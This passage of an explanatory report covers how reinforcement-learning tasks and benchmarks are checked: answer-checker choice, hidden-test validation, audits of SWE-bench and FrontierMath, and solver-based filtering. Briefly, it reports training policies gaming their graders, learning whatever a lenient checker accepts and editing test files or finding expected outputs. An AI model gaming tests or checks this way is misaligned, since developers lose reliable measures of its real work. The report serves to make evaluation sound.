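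To choose a checker for responses, the researchers took 200 answers on which math-verify and o3 disagreed. Two people judged each answer independently and agreed on 168. o3 was right on 94% of those. The sample contains only disagreements, so this result doesn't show how often math-verify is wrong overall.

The choice of checker had a large effect on training. The table gives the average scores on mathematics and science tests for a model with 4 billion parameters, trained on two datasets using three different checkers. The model's average score was 13.3 before training.

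| Checker | DeepScaleR, mostly short answers | Principia Collection |
|---|---|---|
| math-verify | 28.7 | 16.3 |
| general-verifier, a small model trained to compare answers | 29.9 | 9.5 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 30.5 | 31.8 |

The checkers made little difference when answers were short. When answers were complex, training with general-verifier made the model worse, even though general-verifier had agreed with people on 83% of the disputed answers. The published rates imply that it accepted 14 wrong answers in that test, while GPT-OSS-120B accepted two. Each accepted 69 right answers. Wrongly accepted answers may therefore explain the poor result, because a policy can learn to produce whatever the checker accepts.

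Even a perfect test of mathematical equality can give the wrong reward. The expressions x² − 1 and (x − 1)(x + 1) are equal, but only the second answers "Factorise x² − 1". The task should therefore state any required form, such as two decimal places, and the checker should receive the question along with the response and the reference answer.

### Validating software tasks

For software, the check is usually a set of hidden tests. A typical task gives the policy a project's code and a description of a fault, both taken from a public repository. The tests come from the change that originally repaired the fault. Prime Intellect's *Scaling Agentic RL* (July 2026) describes how the company, which provides infrastructure for training models, validates such tasks:

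1. It runs the tests on the original code without any edits. They should fail, since otherwise a policy could earn the reward by doing nothing.
2. It applies the known repair and runs the tests again. They should pass. If they don't, it retries up to ten times, to distinguish tests that always fail from tests that fail only sometimes.
3. It repeats the runs for some datasets and drops tasks with inconsistent results.

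| Dataset | Before validation | After validation | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| R2E-Gym | 4,578 | 4,522 | 99% |
| Scale-SWE | 20,181 | 17,202 | 85% |
| Multi-SWE | 4,703 | 2,232 | 47% |
| SWE-rebench V2 | 32,079 | 6,275 | 20% |

Most of the 56 tasks dropped from R2E-Gym had tests that depended on the network or on timing. Prime Intellect dropped whole programming languages from SWE-rebench V2 because their software environments were broken, so the dataset's low share doesn't mean that 80% of its tasks were individually faulty.

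Retries alone can let an unreliable test through. If a test passes a correct repair only 30% of the time, the repair has a 97% chance of passing at least once in ten attempts. During training, the same test would wrongly reject 70% of correct repairs. A developer should therefore record how often the known repair passes and set a minimum pass rate.

The tests also need to stay hidden until the policy has finished. Prime Intellect has seen policies exploit the grading system in its training runs and warns that they may edit test files or find the expected output.

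Validation can't detect tests that reject other correct repairs, because the known repair passes its own tests by definition. To find these tests, a developer could have an engineer write a second repair from the task description alone. If the second repair is correct but fails, the tests are too strict or the description is incomplete. The developer could also test a deliberately incomplete repair. If it passes, the tests are too lenient.

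### How often expert-made items fail

Several audits in 2026 found many faulty items in well-known test sets. One of these sets was SWE-bench Verified, which contains 500 software tasks and from which experts had already removed many faulty ones in 2024. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), engineers reviewed 138 tasks that o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious faults in 59.4% of these tasks, or about 16% of the full set.

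In 35.5% of the reviewed tasks, the tests required particular implementation details. One test imported the function `get_annotation`, which the task description didn't mention, so many valid solutions failed. In another 18.8%, the tests covered functions missing from the description. One task described a single fault in a mathematical function, but its tests came from a change that repaired three.

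A policy can still pass such tests if it has memorised the original code. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 solved a task requiring an unstated parameter, `edit_only`. Its reasoning included the fact that a later version of the software had introduced the parameter. Training on this task would reward memorisation over programming skill.

OpenAI recommended the newer SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, but withdrew the recommendation after auditing that too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (July 2026) estimates that about 30% of its 731 public tasks are broken. An automated filter first flagged 286 tasks. A review by AI agents, with a researcher making the final decision, found 200 of these broken, and a separate review by engineers found 249. Besides overly strict tests and missing requirements, the reviewers found misleading descriptions and tests that accepted incomplete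 work. This last fault was the one the engineers chose most often for 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, compared with 4.1% in the agents' review. Both reviews covered only the flagged tasks, so they would have missed any faulty task that the filter didn't flag.

Mathematics benchmarks also contain errors. Expert mathematicians wrote and reviewed FrontierMath, a set of very difficult problems with stored answers. Epoch AI, which runs it, originally reported that second reviews of a random sample had found errors in about 1 in 20 problems. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The June update, *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, addressed errors in 42% and left 338 problems. The figures may count errors of different severity, but the increase is large enough to suggest that an ordinary second review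 misses many errors.

These are all test sets, so their error rates don't apply directly to training data. Training problems are often easier to write and check, which should reduce errors, but experts usually give them less attention. The 62% error rate in the BIRD sample does come from training data, but that dataset was already known for its errors.

### Using solvers to find bad items

Expert review of every item is expensive, so developers often have language models attempt the tasks first. Albalak and colleagues did this for much of Big-Math, generating 64 solutions per problem with a small model and five to eight with a large one. They kept a problem if any solution matched the stored answer. A failure to match doesn't prove the stored answer wrong, and they acknowledge that a match doesn't prove it correct, because the models may share a common mistake or have seen the problem before.

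Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, ran a weak model and a strong model 16 times each on every task. They dropped tasks that the strong model never solved and tasks that the weak model solved more often than the strong one. They found that tasks in the second group often had wrong reference answers, which they suspect the weak model had memorised. They also dropped tasks that the weak model solved at least 15 times, because a model would learn little from them.

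Both rules for suspected errors can discard valid tasks by chance. A strong model that solves a hard problem 5% of the time will fail all 16 attempts in 44% of cases. If both models solve a problem half the time, the weak model will score higher in 43% of cases. For science questions, Cheng and colleagues also required the strong model's success rate to be at least 50 percentage points higher than the weak model's, which excludes every question that the strong model solves less than half the time.

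In OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified, reviewers found faults in about 82 of the 138 tasks that o3 often failed. A filter that dropped all 138 would also have removed the other 56 or so, which were hard but had no known fault.

The answers that solvers give are more informative than their success rate alone.

| Answers from several strong solvers | Likely explanation | What to do |
|---|---|---|
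| Most match the stored answer | The task is probably sound | Keep it, unless it is too easy |
| Most agree on a different answer | The stored answer is wrong, or the solvers share a mistake | Have an expert check the stored answer |
| They split between two answers | The task has two readings or two valid answers | Check the wording, then repair or drop the task |
| They give many different answers | The task is hard, or information is missing | Check that the task is complete, then keep it for a stronger policy |

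The solvers should come from different model families, because related models are more likely to share mistakes. Deliberately unanswerable questions need a separate check, since the right response to them is to abstain.

Keeping a hard task in reserve does little harm. If all of a policy's responses fail, the developer loses only computing time. A wrong reference answer is more dangerous when the policy sometimes gives it, because each match reinforces the error. Expert review should therefore start with tasks where strong solvers agree on a different answer and the policy sometimes matches the reference.
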